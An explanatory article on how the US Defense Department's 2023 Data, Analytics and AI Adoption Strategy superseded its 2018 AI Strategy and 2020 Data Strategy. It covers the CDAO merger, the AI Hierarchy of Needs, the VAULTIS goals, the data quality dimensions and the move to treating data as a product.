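# How the Pentagon's 2023 Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy replaced its 2020 Data Strategy

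## The 2020 Data Strategy and the merger that led to its replacement

On 2 November 2023 the US Department of Defense (which has also used the name Department of War since 2025) published a single strategy for data, analytics and artificial intelligence (AI) to replace its 2018 AI Strategy and 2020 Data Strategy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the department had formed in 2022 from four earlier organizations, wrote the new strategy. The *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) states that it "builds upon and supersedes" both predecessors.

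The 2023 strategy "supersedes" the 2020 Data Strategy only in a limited sense. A department strategy is guidance that sets aims and assigns work internally. It is not a statute, and only Congress can change the laws on who controls the department's data. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks called the 2023 text "a guide" in her foreword. The new strategy also left much in place. The department's Components (the military departments, combatant commands, defense agencies and others) already had plans for carrying out the 2020 strategy. In an appendix, the Department of Defense told them that those plans were "still sound" and asked only that they bring them closer to the new strategy over time. A 2021 memorandum on data sharing was not among the superseded documents either.

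### The framework of 2020

The department released the Data Strategy on 8 October 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Issues Strategy to Better Harness Data*. David Spirk led the work. He had become Chief Data Officer (CDO), the official responsible for the department's data policy, that June. Eileen Vidrine, the Air Force's chief data officer, said in Defense Systems' *USAF primed to launch new phase of data strategy* (2020) that Spirk wrote the strategy jointly with her, Tom Sasala of the Navy and David Markowitz of the Army.

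After its *Executive Summary*, the 2020 Data Strategy acknowledges that the Department of Defense had lacked the data management needed to get trusted, usable data to commanders and other decision-makers in real time. Its weapons and software often could not exchange data directly, and the extra human-machine interfaces that bridged the gaps caused delays and errors. The department also needed more people with data skills. The strategy's vision was a "data-centric" organization, which would put data to work quickly and widely to gain an edge in military operations and run more efficiently. Such an organization treats data as the permanent asset and keeps it separate from any one application, so that many tools can use it.

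Spirk's office chose three areas for early work. Joint all-domain operations meant using data on the battlefield across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Senior leader decision support meant giving the department's top officials live data instead of static slides. Business analytics covered budgets, procurement, inventory, logistics and personnel.

Eight guiding principles applied to all data work:

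1. Data is a strategic asset. The department should manage data as deliberately as it manages weapons, people and supplies.
2. Collective data stewardship. Data stewards set policy on access and quality, data custodians enforce it, and functional data managers look after quality from day to day.
3. Data ethics. Ethical use comes first in any plan to collect, use or share data.
4. Data collection. Systems should capture data electronically at the moment of its creation, tag it, and keep a record of where it came from.
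5. Enterprise-wide data access and availability. Sharing is the default, and exceptions need a basis in law or department-wide policy.
6. Data for AI training. The CDO, together with the Components, will create rules for managing labeled training data and the models that developers build from it.
7. Data fit for purpose. Users should be able to find good data and understand it in the context of their intended use, with care for unintended bias.
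8. Design for compliance. New IT systems should automate security and record-keeping as far as possible.

Sharing by default was the largest cultural change on the list. The Department of Defense described it as a shift from the "need to know" to the "responsibility to provide". The compliance principle came closest to a sanction, because a system that did not comply with data policy could lose future funding and its authorization to operate, the formal permission a system needs to run.

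Four "essential capabilities" were to support every goal. Architecture meant cloud services and open designs that the department could change quickly. Standards meant common ways to represent and share data, from industry where practical. Governance meant the policies, metrics and oversight for managing data from creation to disposal. By March 2021, Spirk was spending the most time on the fourth, talent and culture, according to *Official Explains DOD Data Strategy* (Vergun, 2021).

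The goals were seven properties that all department data should have, and their initials spell VAULTIS. Each goal had a set of objectives, and the table gives one objective per goal.

| Goal | Meaning in plain words | One of the objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Users can find out that the data exists, where it is and who is responsible for it | A catalog covers every data source |
| Accessible | Authorized users can get the data when they need it | Programs can request data through standard, documented interfaces |
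| Understandable | Users can find a description of what the data contains and where it applies | A common dictionary defines the data elements |
| Linked | Users can connect related data from different sources | Data carries globally unique identifiers |
| Trustworthy | Users can rely on the data when they make a decision | A record of the data's origin stays attached to it for life |
| Interoperable | Systems can exchange data without losing its meaning | Every system has a documented exchange format, including those of coalition partners |
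| Secure | Unauthorized people cannot use or alter the data | Auditors can trace all access, use and disposal |

None of the strategy's 34 objectives had a numerical target or a deadline. The Department of Defense left measurement to implementation plans that each Component would write, using metrics supplied by a council of data officers. Nextgov's *DOD Unveils First Enterprisewide Data Strategy* described the document as light on detail about implementation. An official who briefed reporters suggested counting the data sets in the catalog. Spirk proposed a more ambitious measure, a "recognizably faster" tempo of military operations, according to the Department of Defense's *Warfighters, Decision-Makers at Center of DOD Data Strategy* (2020). A faster tempo would be hard to measure and even harder to attribute to better data. As a result, there is no agreed measure from the time for judging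 whether the 2020 strategy worked.

### The AI Strategy of 2018

The department also replaced a classified AI strategy that the public has seen only in summary. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan approved the strategy in June 2018, and the department released an unclassified summary on 12 February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). Some sources, such as Crowell & Moring's *DoD Releases Additional Guidance on the Department's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2023), therefore date the strategy to 2019. The summary made a new body, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the focal point of the department's plans. The JAIC would build a common foundation of shared data, reusable tools, standards and cloud services that units across the department could use to develop their own AI. It would also pass lessons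 between research laboratories and military users. The department promised to lead in military ethics and AI safety through ethical principles, research into AI that can explain its decisions, new testing methods and talks with other countries. In 2023 the CDAO condensed these plans into three points: centralized infrastructure for AI development, a bridge from the research community, and international leadership in ethics and safety. The first point is a little unfair to the original strategy, which proposed a common foundation in order to enable "decentralized development and experimentation".

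### The Data Decrees of 2021

Seven months after the release of the Data Strategy, Hicks turned parts of it into orders. Her memorandum of 5 May 2021, the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), contains five rules that she called the "DoD Data Decrees":

1. Maximize data sharing and the rights to use data. All department data is an "enterprise resource", which means that it serves the whole department and not just the office that collected it.
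2. Publish data assets in the department's federated data catalog, a shared listing of data that many organizations hold, together with common specifications for connecting to them.
3. Use automated interfaces that outside systems can reach and machines can read. Build them with industry-standard, non-proprietary and preferably open-source technology.
4. Store data in a way that does not tie it to any particular platform, hardware or software.
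5. Follow industry best practice for authentication, access management, encryption and monitoring, and protect data in storage, in transit and in use.

Hicks's decrees mostly repeated the content of the 2020 Data Strategy but were worded as requirements. The 2020 Data Strategy had said that data "should be made available", while Hicks wrote that the department "will apply" the decrees. The department moved to enforce them again in 2026. The rules on interfaces and storage also affected contractors, since a supplier that keeps data in a proprietary format can make it costly for the department to switch to another.

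Hicks also confirmed that the CDO should have access to all department data, help settle disputes over data sharing, and oversee the Data Strategy. She named Advana, a data and analytics platform whose name is short for "Advancing Analytics", as the single authoritative platform for the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and their principal staff. Anyone who wanted to use a different platform needed approval from both the department's CDO and their Component's CDO.

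Another order in the memorandum pointed toward the merger. Hicks asked for an assessment, due on 1 July 2021, of whether the CDO should become independent of the Chief Information Officer (CIO), who runs the department's networks and IT. The assessment also had to include options for consolidating the data work of the Secretary's own staff.

### Four offices become one

By then several offices had responsibility for the data that AI depends on. Under the 2018 strategy the JAIC was to lead "strategic data acquisition" and set up unified data stores. Under the 2020 strategy the CDO was to write the rules for training data and models. Advana, the platform that combined much of the department's business data, belonged to the Comptroller, the department's chief financial officer. In December 2021 a senior official told reporters that the department had set up the CDO, the JAIC and the Defense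 Digital Service (a team of technologists that reported directly to the Secretary) so that each worked "as if the others don't exist" (Federal News Network, *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services*, 2021). In the official's view, this led to poor integration and to overlaps and gaps that nobody managed.

Hicks created the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO) on 8 December 2021, effective 1 February 2022. Her first memorandum covered the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the CDO. Her second, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), added Advana and gave the CDAO the lead on strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI.

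The merger had limits. A companion memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), left cybersecurity, cloud services and networks with the CIO. It left AI policy for research and early prototypes with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so the CDAO took over only once a technology was ready for trials in operations. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 also required the CDO to report through the CIO, which Hicks could not change by memorandum. She moved the CDO's staff to the CDAO, "operationally aligned" the CDO with it, and asked for a draft proposal that Congress amend the law.

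The new office therefore inherited two strategies that divided work it now did as a single organization. The AI Strategy centered on the JAIC, which no longer existed as a separate body. The Data Strategy relied on the CIO to promote compliance by controlling IT investment and certifying budgets, although the CDO's staff had left the CIO's organization. Both included plans for shared data, common standards and a trained workforce, but with different offices in charge. Hicks had founded the CDAO to integrate this work, and revising the strategies separately would have kept the old division in the department's formal plans.

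### Drafting and release

Craig Martell, who had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft, became the first permanent head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in June 2022. He and his team began by assessing data, analytics and AI work at all levels of the department. They spoke to military commanders, who most often asked for better analytics and dashboards, and studied the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had set up. Martell presented the results to a House subcommittee in March 2023 in the CDAO's *Statement for the Record* (2023), which also included a "Digital Hierarchy of Needs", a forerunner of the pyramid in the final strategy. The Components thus contributed to the assessment, but the department credited only the CDAO with writing the strategy, whereas Vidrine had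 named the military departments' data officers as partners in the 2020 strategy.

Martell told Congress that the Data Strategy and the 2021 memorandum had brought once-separate stores of data into a "federated data ecosystem", one in which many organizations hold data under common standards. He cited Advana's more than 390 data sources and 31,000 users in support. Those figures show that one central platform had grown large, but they are much weaker evidence of how easily data moved between the Components' own systems.

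Martell disagreed with the first of the 2020 principles, that data is a "strategic asset". His office, the CDAO, was still committed to that idea in March. By early May, when the CDAO had begun a review of the Data Strategy, he was calling "asset" the wrong metaphor, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO initiates review of Pentagon's enterprise data strategy* (2023). He argued that data was "a product", with customers whose needs conflict and an owner who has to work to meet them. The office would not yet say whether the review would lead to a new strategy or a revision of the old one.

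The Department of Defense eventually justified a new strategy mostly by pointing to changes since 2020. Companies now sold more tools for managing data and building AI across separate organizations, which made a decentralized approach more practical. The department had also learned from experiments and early use how good and how available data must be for advanced analytics and AI to work at scale. Defense Daily's *Pentagon's CDAO Developing Guidance To Implement New AI Strategy* described the new strategy as a shift to a decentralized approach that takes advantage of industry's recent advances.

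The department's security reviewers cleared the text for publication on 27 June 2023, less than eight weeks after the report of the review. The strategy was released 128 days later, whereas the 2020 strategy had been released eight days after clearance. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023) reported that officials had planned to publish by the end of the summer. In its announcement, *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), the Department of Defense gave no reason for the delay. At the launch Hicks told reporters that the strategy took account of recent advances in federated environments, decentralized data management and generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The first two are present throughout the text, but the term "generative AI" does not appear in it.

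## The AI Hierarchy of Needs and the six goals that support it

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) organized the 2023 strategy around a pyramid called the AI Hierarchy of Needs. The name recalls Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which basic needs such as food and safety come before higher ones. In the CDAO's version, AI depends on analytics, and both depend on good data. The Department of Defense wanted to use the pyramid to assess how ready it was for AI and to guide the strategy's goals. The CDAO later expanded the pyramid into *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a set of questions for organizations to ask themselves.

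### What the pyramid contains

Quality data is the base of the hierarchy because every analytic tool and AI system needs data that decision-makers can trust. After ten months as head of the CDAO, Martell defined quality data as data that is correct, has an owner, is easy to access and is updated often enough, according to AFCEA's *Quality Data and Validation Are Critical for AI*. An appendix to the strategy divides data quality into seven dimensions.

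The middle layer, "insightful analytics and metrics", covers the basic models and visual displays that leaders need to understand their area and what drives results in it. In March 2024 Martell told Congress that his office had spent much of the past year moving officials from metrics of effort to metrics of outcome, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025). A metric of effort might count the repairs a unit carried out, while a metric of outcome might measure the share of its vehicles that run.

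Responsible AI is at the top of the hierarchy. Until the department redefined the term in 2026, it meant designing, building and using AI under the department's five ethical principles, which say AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The definition also included faster insights and better mission results, so this layer covers useful AI as well as the rules for it.

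Data governance supports the data and analytics layers. Assurance supports Responsible AI and consists of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, which together check whether a system meets its specification and does what its users need. "Enablers", such as hiring and training people with digital skills, surround the pyramid.

The strategy has three layers, but the Department of Defense's press release listed five elements: quality data, governance, insightful analytics and metrics, assurance, and Responsible AI. The list combined the layers with the two processes that support them, governance and assurance. Nextgov's *DOD’s new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption* then described the last four elements as "progressive tiers" above data. That reading makes governance a stage between data and analytics, whereas the CDAO wanted governance to support both at once.

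### Where the pyramid came from

Martell was using the phrase "hierarchy of needs" by September 2022, about three months after he took office. He wanted the CDAO to work on data, then metrics, then analytics, and to add AI only once the necessary infrastructure was in place, as Buchaniec (2022) reported in *Pentagon artificial intelligence official says real data to guide work*. In January 2023 he said that the four organizations merged to form the CDAO together "create" the hierarchy, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s AI chief says data labeling is key to win race* (2023). Three of them fit a layer fairly well: the Chief Data Officer's staff worked on data, Advana on analytics and the JAIC on AI, but the Defense Digital Service's general technologists don't clearly fit any layer.

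The "Digital Hierarchy of Needs" in his March 2023 testimony was the first full version, and it changed in several ways before November.

| Part | March 2023 testimony | November 2023 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Quality data | Quality data |
| Middle | Advanced analytics | Insightful analytics and metrics |
| Top | AI/ML services | Responsible AI |
| Supporting processes | Not listed separately | Data governance and assurance |
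| Enablers | Key enablers | Enablers, such as digital talent management |

The top layer changed most, from "AI/ML services" (ML stands for machine learning) to "Responsible AI". The former covered what the CDAO would provide to developers, including data labeling, catalogs of models and testing tools, which Martell called "scaffolding". In December 2022 he said that the CDAO had first expected to produce modeling tools itself but had since given up that idea, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s AI ambitions require high-quality data, CDAO’s Martell says* (2022). "Responsible AI" is a standard for all of the department's AI, whoever builds it. Such a standard probably suited a department-wide strategy better than a list of one office's services.

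Governance and assurance were new as separate parts of the pyramid, but Martell had already covered both in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's testimony. He discussed data governance under quality data, and testing and responsible AI under AI/ML services. The enablers' place was less settled. Margie Palmieri, Martell's deputy, told Bloomberg Government they were the "first piece" of the hierarchy, and gave the ability to buy from commercial vendors as an example.

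The data scientist Monica Rogati published an article called "The AI Hierarchy of Needs" in 2017, which also put data at the bottom and AI at the top. Martell did not mention her in his 2023 testimony, and her name does not appear in the strategy. Despite the shared title, he and Rogati could have adapted Maslow's hierarchy of needs independently.

### The six goals

The CDAO described the strategy's six goals as interdependent, so the table's last column lists only the part of the pyramid that each goal seems, from its content, to support most directly.

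| Goal | Main plans | Part of the pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Improve foundational data management | Raise the quality and availability of data and make its owners responsible for it | Quality data |
| Deliver capabilities for enterprise business and joint warfighting impact | Design and test analytics and AI tools side by side with users | Analytics and Responsible AI |
| Strengthen governance and remove policy barriers | Have Components name clear leaders, and revise rules that needlessly block sharing | Data governance and Responsible AI |
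| Invest in interoperable, federated infrastructure | Provide computing power and platforms, and share them where needs are common | All three layers |
| Advance the data, analytics, and AI ecosystem | Work with industry, universities, other agencies and allies | Enablers |
| Expand digital talent management | Hire, train and keep people for the most critical roles | Enablers |

None of the six goals is devoted to assurance, although the CDAO called it "imperative" for Responsible AI. The strategy discusses testing mainly under the goal of delivering capabilities, where tools that pass rigorous tests get a clear path to long-term support and wide use.

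Under the ecosystem goal, leaders should obtain software in the order "adopt-buy-create". They should first adopt what the department already has, then look at the commercial market, and build their own only for military needs that neither can meet. Under the talent goal, the strategy acknowledges that the department's infrastructure was an obstacle to hiring from leading technology companies. Until that changed, the department would concentrate on retraining its own people for roles such as data architect and data steward.

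### When to share infrastructure

The infrastructure goal breaks most clearly with the 2018 AI Strategy, under which the JAIC was to build a common foundation. At the launch, Martell said that a central pipeline for building AI made sense in 2018 because companies did not yet sell one, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD releases new AI adoption strategy building on industry advancements* (2023). By 2022, he said, every major vendor did, so Components could use whichever pipeline they needed, but they had to follow common practices for monitoring and evaluating models, labeling data and making it accessible. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Struggles to Exploit Advances in AI* also describes the strategy as moving decisions about buying AI from a central office to commands and agencies.

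The rule in the strategy is more restrictive than Martell's summary of it. It asks two things about any piece of infrastructure. "Outcome commonality" is how far different organizations need the same result, and "implementation complexity" is how hard a shared service would be to set up and move to. The answers lead to different arrangements:

- Where needs are common and the move is fairly simple, organizations should adopt a shared service quickly.
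- Where needs are highly specialized, organizations must keep their own infrastructure.
- Where needs are common but the move is hard, leaders weigh the costs against the benefits and keep separate systems if the costs are greater.

For example, two headquarters that track travel spending similarly should probably share a platform, but a unit that processes radar data on a ship with little bandwidth probably shouldn't share one with them.

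Component leaders apply the rule to themselves, which is its weak point. The CDAO set no threshold for "highly specialized", and a leader who wants to keep a separate platform can usually find some cost of moving. The CDAO seems to have expected this, since it told leaders to understand how far their requirements were "truly specialized".

AI infrastructure is an exception. Few people have the expertise to customize safe and reliable AI systems, so even Components with specialized needs "will seek to centralize certain AI development platforms" and use shared services for responsible AI as much as possible. This is hard to reconcile with Martell's remark that Components could use whichever pipeline they needed, though both can be true if a Component chooses a commercial platform and then brings its own developers together on it. The CDAO did not specify which platforms it meant or who would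 run them. The main change from 2018 was therefore that vendors replaced the JAIC as the makers of the tools, while some centralization remained.

Relying on vendors could leave the department's data locked in silos. Martell told reporters that preventing this would be the "biggest challenge", according to Defense One's *DOD’s new AI and data strategy gives industry a challenge* (2023). If each Component buys a different product and each vendor keeps data in a closed format, a federated system becomes a collection of separate ones. Martell was encouraged by his talks with Palantir, Google, Oracle and Microsoft. The strategy's provisions on open standards, data rights and contracts that avoid dependence on one vendor offer firmer protection than those talks, provided that contracting officers enforce them.

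### A dashboard before a model

The CDAO illustrated how to handle requests for advanced AI or analytics with the example of a user who wants an advanced decision-support model "with recurring excursion capability". In military analysis, an excursion is a rerun of a model with some assumption changed. The CDAO suggested that in the near term the user could field a simpler dashboard to see the current situation more clearly and work out better questions.

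Suppose a logistics officer wants to predict how a port closure would affect the supply of spare parts. A dashboard would first show where the parts are now. To build it, a team has to connect the stock records of several depots, and the officer may notice that one depot's entries are months old. Correcting them improves both the dashboard and the data for a later model. The officer might even find that the dashboard is enough. In AFCEA's *Clean Data First, Develop AI Later*, Martell said that good data and a good dashboard could satisfy 80% of the demand for AI. The figure sounds like a rough estimate, but it explains why he put so much effort into the lower layers.

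In the example, analytics comes before the advanced model, as in the pyramid, but the team builds the dashboard without waiting for perfect data. The CDAO expected business analytics to improve data quality "through use". Martell had similarly testified that digital teams inside the combatant commands found poor data by trying to solve real operational problems with it, and then improved it. Some of the work on the pyramid's base therefore depends on work higher up, so the department cannot finish each layer before starting the next.

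Martell's descriptions of the order varied. In 2022 he described a sequence that ended with AI. At the launch he called the hierarchy a logical starting point, not a temporal one, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils New AI Adoption Strategy*. McKay's *U.S. Department of Defense Releases New AI Strategy to Accelerate AI Adoption* reported that work on all layers would proceed at the same time. Yet in March 2024 Martell seemed to describe a schedule, telling Congress that his office used the hierarchy to analyze "what needs to get done when".

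These statements are easiest to reconcile if the order applies to each project and not to the department as a whole. A model that predicts engine failures needs sound maintenance records but not clean payroll data. On this reading, the pyramid is useful to a project manager but less useful for setting budgets, because it does not show how much the department should spend on data in general and how much on AI projects that could start now.

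### The dispute over putting data first

Martell based his case on how machine learning works. A model finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions, or as he told the Associated Press, AI is "counting the past to predict the future". If the records are wrong, the patterns will be wrong too, and he said at the launch that without high-quality data, both analytics and AI were "a fool's errand". The middle layer matters because without metrics, nobody can tell how good the predictions are.

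He also argued that good data takes a lot of labor. To train a system to recognize tanks, people must label many images as "tank" or "not tank". He said in January 2023 that machine learning would therefore take up military personnel positions instead of freeing them. He believed China's advantage was cheap labor for labeling, not better algorithms, but he gave no figures. Labeling also takes people who know the subject, such as experts in missile targeting. The department could hire companies to help, and the CDAO was piloting a labeling service, but the department could not buy this knowledge off the shelf as it could a commercial AI pipeline.

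Others reached similar conclusions. Hicks said that the war in Ukraine showed the need for good data that reaches decision-makers. Goldman and Grossman argue in *From Data to Victory* that militaries racing to deploy AI are in "the wrong race" and should compete for analytic superiority, which includes collecting data, building models and putting them into military systems, while preventing an adversary from doing the same. Their argument supports investing in every step, from data collection to military use, more than it supports putting data first.

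The main resistance came from people with urgent problems. Martell acknowledged a large faction that cared only about the "fight tonight", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Fight tonight’ vs ‘Getting it right’* (2024). He conceded that if this were the only aim, data quality would not matter much, and the department could pay a contractor for a stand-alone system. But it had done so for decades, and the resulting systems could not exchange data. Quick fixes also break, and if the sergeant who built a tool at a hackathon has moved to another post, there may be no one to repair it during a war. This is a good argument for the department as a whole, but it is less persuasive to an individual commander, who bears the delay now while much of the benefit goes to other units later.

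Nextgov's *DOD's new data king is skeptical of AI ‘pixie dust’* (2022) reported that a data platform for monitoring arms deliveries to Ukraine added to the burden on soldiers who were trying to move weapons quickly. Martell replied that the department had to solve such problems before the "next Ukraine". He accepted the added burden on soldiers so that the department would be better prepared next time.

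Martell's argument for putting data first is harder to apply to generative AI, because a large language model comes already trained, mostly on text that the department neither collected nor labeled. A programmer can use one to find bugs without any improvement in the department's data. Hicks said at the launch that officials had found more than 180 possible uses for such tools, including debugging, but that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. Defense One attributed this largely to the department's lack of control over the training data. Some of the other uses, such as assessing battle damage, still require current and accurate data from the department. The case for putting data first is therefore strong only for uses that depend on the department's own information.

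In ClearanceJobs' *DoD AI Vision Offers New Opportunities for Job Seekers With Key Skillsets* (2024), the industry analyst Rob Enderle made a different complaint, that the hierarchy lacked any defense of AI against hostile interference. He was right that no layer covers it, but the CDAO addressed the subject elsewhere. The strategy calls for rigorous protection against new technical vulnerabilities, and Martell's testimony described planned tools for testing whether models could withstand attacks.

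By 2026 the department's leaders were putting more weight on speed. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in data sharing, testing and evaluation as "operational risks". Easier data sharing would strengthen the base of the pyramid. Faster testing could help or harm the top, depending on whether officials remove needless paperwork or the checks themselves.

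## What was kept and what changed in the rules for managing data

Most of the new rules for managing data are in Appendix A of the 2023 strategy, a four-page supplement on quality data. There, the Department of Defense kept all seven VAULTIS attributes (visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure) and said the Components' existing plans were therefore "still sound". It also added a second checklist, the seven data quality dimensions. In the main text, it changed who is responsible for data.

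### VAULTIS in both versions

Five of the seven definitions repeat the 2020 text word for word. The department changed only "secure" and "trustworthy".

The edit to "secure" matters more. In 2020 the Department of Defense called data secure when its users knew that nobody could use or alter it without permission. Since 2023 users must also understand their "data safeguarding responsibilities" and "follow classification management procedures". Users could previously count on others to provide security, but now it is partly their own job. This makes sense if more people will share data, because each new user can leak it. Users can also create secrets by accident when they combine harmless data sets into a revealing one. The 2020 strategy asked data stewards to watch for that.

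Under "trustworthy", the 2020 strategy referred to users' confidence in "all aspects of data", while the 2023 strategy refers to their confidence in "all aspects of their use of the data". A correct figure can still mislead someone who uses it for the wrong purpose. The department also moved the 2020 warning that flawed interpretation could have "potentially fatal outcomes" from "understandable" to "trustworthy".

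Both strategies define "interoperable" to cover producers and consumers of data, although the executive summary of the 2020 strategy mentions only consumers. Martell used that shorter version in his March 2023 testimony, so anyone who compares the testimony with the 2023 strategy could easily mistake the mention of producers for an addition.

The department made larger changes to the detail below the definitions, replacing the 34 objectives of 2020 with 21 assessment questions. The objectives had described finished states, such as a catalog of every data source, whereas the questions let a Component describe its progress. The change removed some specific demands from the strategy, including globally unique identifiers for linking data, but the CDAO still wanted them. Its *Data Quality Priorities & Needs*, a presentation to industry, listed technical guidance in development for each attribute,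 with unique identifiers under "linked" and records of origin under "trustworthy".

### The seven data quality dimensions

In March 2023 Martell told Congress that quality data "must possess" the seven VAULTIS attributes, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The final strategy instead separates VAULTIS from data quality. VAULTIS is mostly about whether people can find, obtain and use data, while the quality dimensions are mostly about whether its contents are right.

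| Dimension | Meaning in plain words | One of the test questions, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The data matches reality | How often do values match the ground truth? |
| Completeness | The expected information is there | Which fields may be empty, and how often are they? |
| Conformity | The data follows agreed standards and rules | Does the format match the standard? |
| Consistency | A value appears the same way everywhere | Do other data sets with the same values disagree? |
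| Uniqueness | Each event has exactly one record | Are there duplicate records? |
| Integrity | The data's origin and history are known | Could anyone tamper with, corrupt or poison the data on its way? |
| Timeliness | The data is available soon enough after the event | How often do users need updates? |

The 2020 strategy had already called for data that is "accurate, complete, timely", and one of its objectives was to use quality management techniques, but it did not name any. The CDAO turned this general demand into a list that a data owner can work through.

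Components need both good data and the VAULTIS framework. The Department of Defense warned that poor data would "negate the utility of the VAULTIS framework", while good data that does not fit the framework would be "of limited value" to analytics and AI. For example, a better catalog only helps more people find the wrong numbers if the stock list is inaccurate. Planners may also order parts the department already has if an accurate list is stored only on one clerk's computer.

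The two lists overlap: integrity is close to "trustworthy", and conformity is close to "interoperable". Within the quality dimensions, accuracy and conformity both include questions about format, so a Component that adds up its defects could count the same one twice.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. A depot has a table of spare parts with 1,000 rows. Forty rows are duplicates of other rows, 100 rows have no part number, and 30 part numbers have the wrong format. The depot could score the table as follows:

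- **Uniqueness:** 960 of the 1,000 rows are distinct records, or 96%.
- **Completeness:** 900 of the 1,000 rows have a part number, or 90%.
- **Conformity:** 870 of the 900 part numbers have the right format, or 96.7%.

These scores depend on what the depot counts. If the table has ten columns and no other faults, 9,900 of its 10,000 cells are filled, so completeness by cell is 99%. Conformity rises to 99.7%, because 9,870 of the 9,900 filled cells have the right format. Owners can measure completeness by data set, row or column under the CDAO's definition, so 90% and 99% are both valid. Completeness also depends on the order of cleaning. If the depot deletes the 40 duplicates first, completeness by row could be anywhere from 89.6% to 93.8%, depending on how many of them lacked a part number.

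None of the three scores measures accuracy. A table could score 100% on each and still list 12 rotor blades on a shelf that is empty, an error that someone would have to count the stock to find.

The depot would then turn to the VAULTIS questions:

- **Visible:** Can a planner at another base discover that the table exists and who is responsible for it?
- **Accessible:** Can that planner get the table when needed?
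- **Understandable:** Does a description explain whether "quantity" means single parts or boxes?
- **Linked:** Can the planner connect the table to maintenance records? For 130 rows the answer is probably no, because the part number is missing or malformed.
- **Trustworthy:** Is this the official stock record, or does someone need to check it against another one first?
- **Interoperable:** Can the planner's software read the table without losing the meaning of any column?
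- **Secure:** Would the table reveal which aircraft cannot fly if someone combined it with repair schedules?

The "linked" answer is a small example of the CDAO's warning. The depot can publish the table in every catalog, but 13% of it will be nearly useless to anyone who searches by part number.

The 2023 strategy sets no minimum scores for data quality. The department told Components to develop their own metrics because "user needs and local requirements are the basis of data quality". This is reasonable, since a table that is 90% complete may be fine for estimating next year's budget but dangerous for deciding whether a squadron can deploy. The drawback is that scores from different Components may not be comparable, and owners choose the standard for their own work.

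The CDAO later chose to publish the scores and let users decide. In its *Data Mesh Reference Architecture* (2024), a technical blueprint for the department's data systems, a quality service "grades" data and attaches the grade, so that users can judge whether the data is precise and accurate enough for their purpose. The grade helps only if it comes with an explanation of how the data's owner calculated it. In its own data strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) chose to set some quality thresholds for the whole organization and others for each subject area. It also listed an inability to measure "data readiness and effectiveness" among its current problems.

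### From asset to product

Martell's view of data as a product replaced the 2020 principle that data is a strategic asset. A data product has a named owner who maintains it to meet its users' needs. Waterston's briefing on command and control, *CJADC2*, gives munition availability and the tracked positions of friendly forces as examples of data products. These products belong to data domains, which are subject areas, such as logistics, whose experts own and manage the data.

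The Department of Defense contrasted this approach with a "centralized data team" that manages everything. It expected better data, smaller backlogs, lower storage costs and less duplication over time, but gave no estimates. It also conceded that the approach would not make the department less complex.

This plan closely follows the "data mesh", an approach that the technologist Zhamak Dehghani set out in *Data Mesh Principles and Logical Architecture* (2020), two months after the department released its Data Strategy. In her example of a media company, the team that runs podcasts knows them best, so it, rather than a central data team, should supply the data on who listened to them. Data becomes harder to find and trust as more teams supply it, so Dehghani proposes treating data as a product. Each domain, such as podcasts, has a product owner who is judged partly on data quality and user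 satisfaction.

Her approach has two further principles. A shared platform gives domain teams tools that they could not easily build themselves, and a joint governance group sets the few rules that everyone must follow. The CDAO later quoted the 2023 strategy's passage on data domains and products and called it "a direct call for a mesh", though the strategy does not use the word. Decentralized ownership still depends on many shared services. The blueprint lists 15, including a catalog, search and unique identifiers.

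Vocabulary is one example of how the two fit together. In 2020 the department wanted one comprehensive data dictionary. In the 2024 blueprint, each domain can keep its own terms, and a service uses a central vocabulary to translate between them. In the CDAO's example, an aircrew reports "flying blue forces", meaning friendly aircraft, while a ship reports a "blue-water vessel", meaning a civilian sailboat on the open ocean. The service would distinguish the two meanings of "blue".

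### How much the new language changed

At a conference in November 2023, William Streilein, the CDAO's chief technology officer, argued for calling data a product. The department had talked about data as an asset, he said, but "what do you do with assets? You hoard them", according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Sees Data as a Product Amid AI Development*. Calling data a product implies that it has little value until someone uses it.

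Streilein's point is unfair to the 2020 strategy, which called data an asset but also made sharing the default. It works better as a claim about habits, since an official who hears "strategic asset" may well think first of guarding it. But the habit continued after the language changed. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth was still criticizing "data hoarding", according to Carahsoft's *Department of War* (2026), a technology reseller's summary of his AI plans. Officials often have stronger reasons to withhold data than what it is called, such as fear of being blamed for a leak or of facing awkward questions about their figures.

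The department also kept using the old term, "asset." The 2023 strategy describes its data-as-a-product approach as "consistent with" Hicks's 2021 memorandum, *Creating Data Advantage*, but that memorandum opens with the sentence "Data is a strategic asset" and does not use the word "product." In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told Components to list their "data assets" in catalogs. The old principle is also the title of an INFORMS article on the Army, *Data as a Strategic Asset* (2026).

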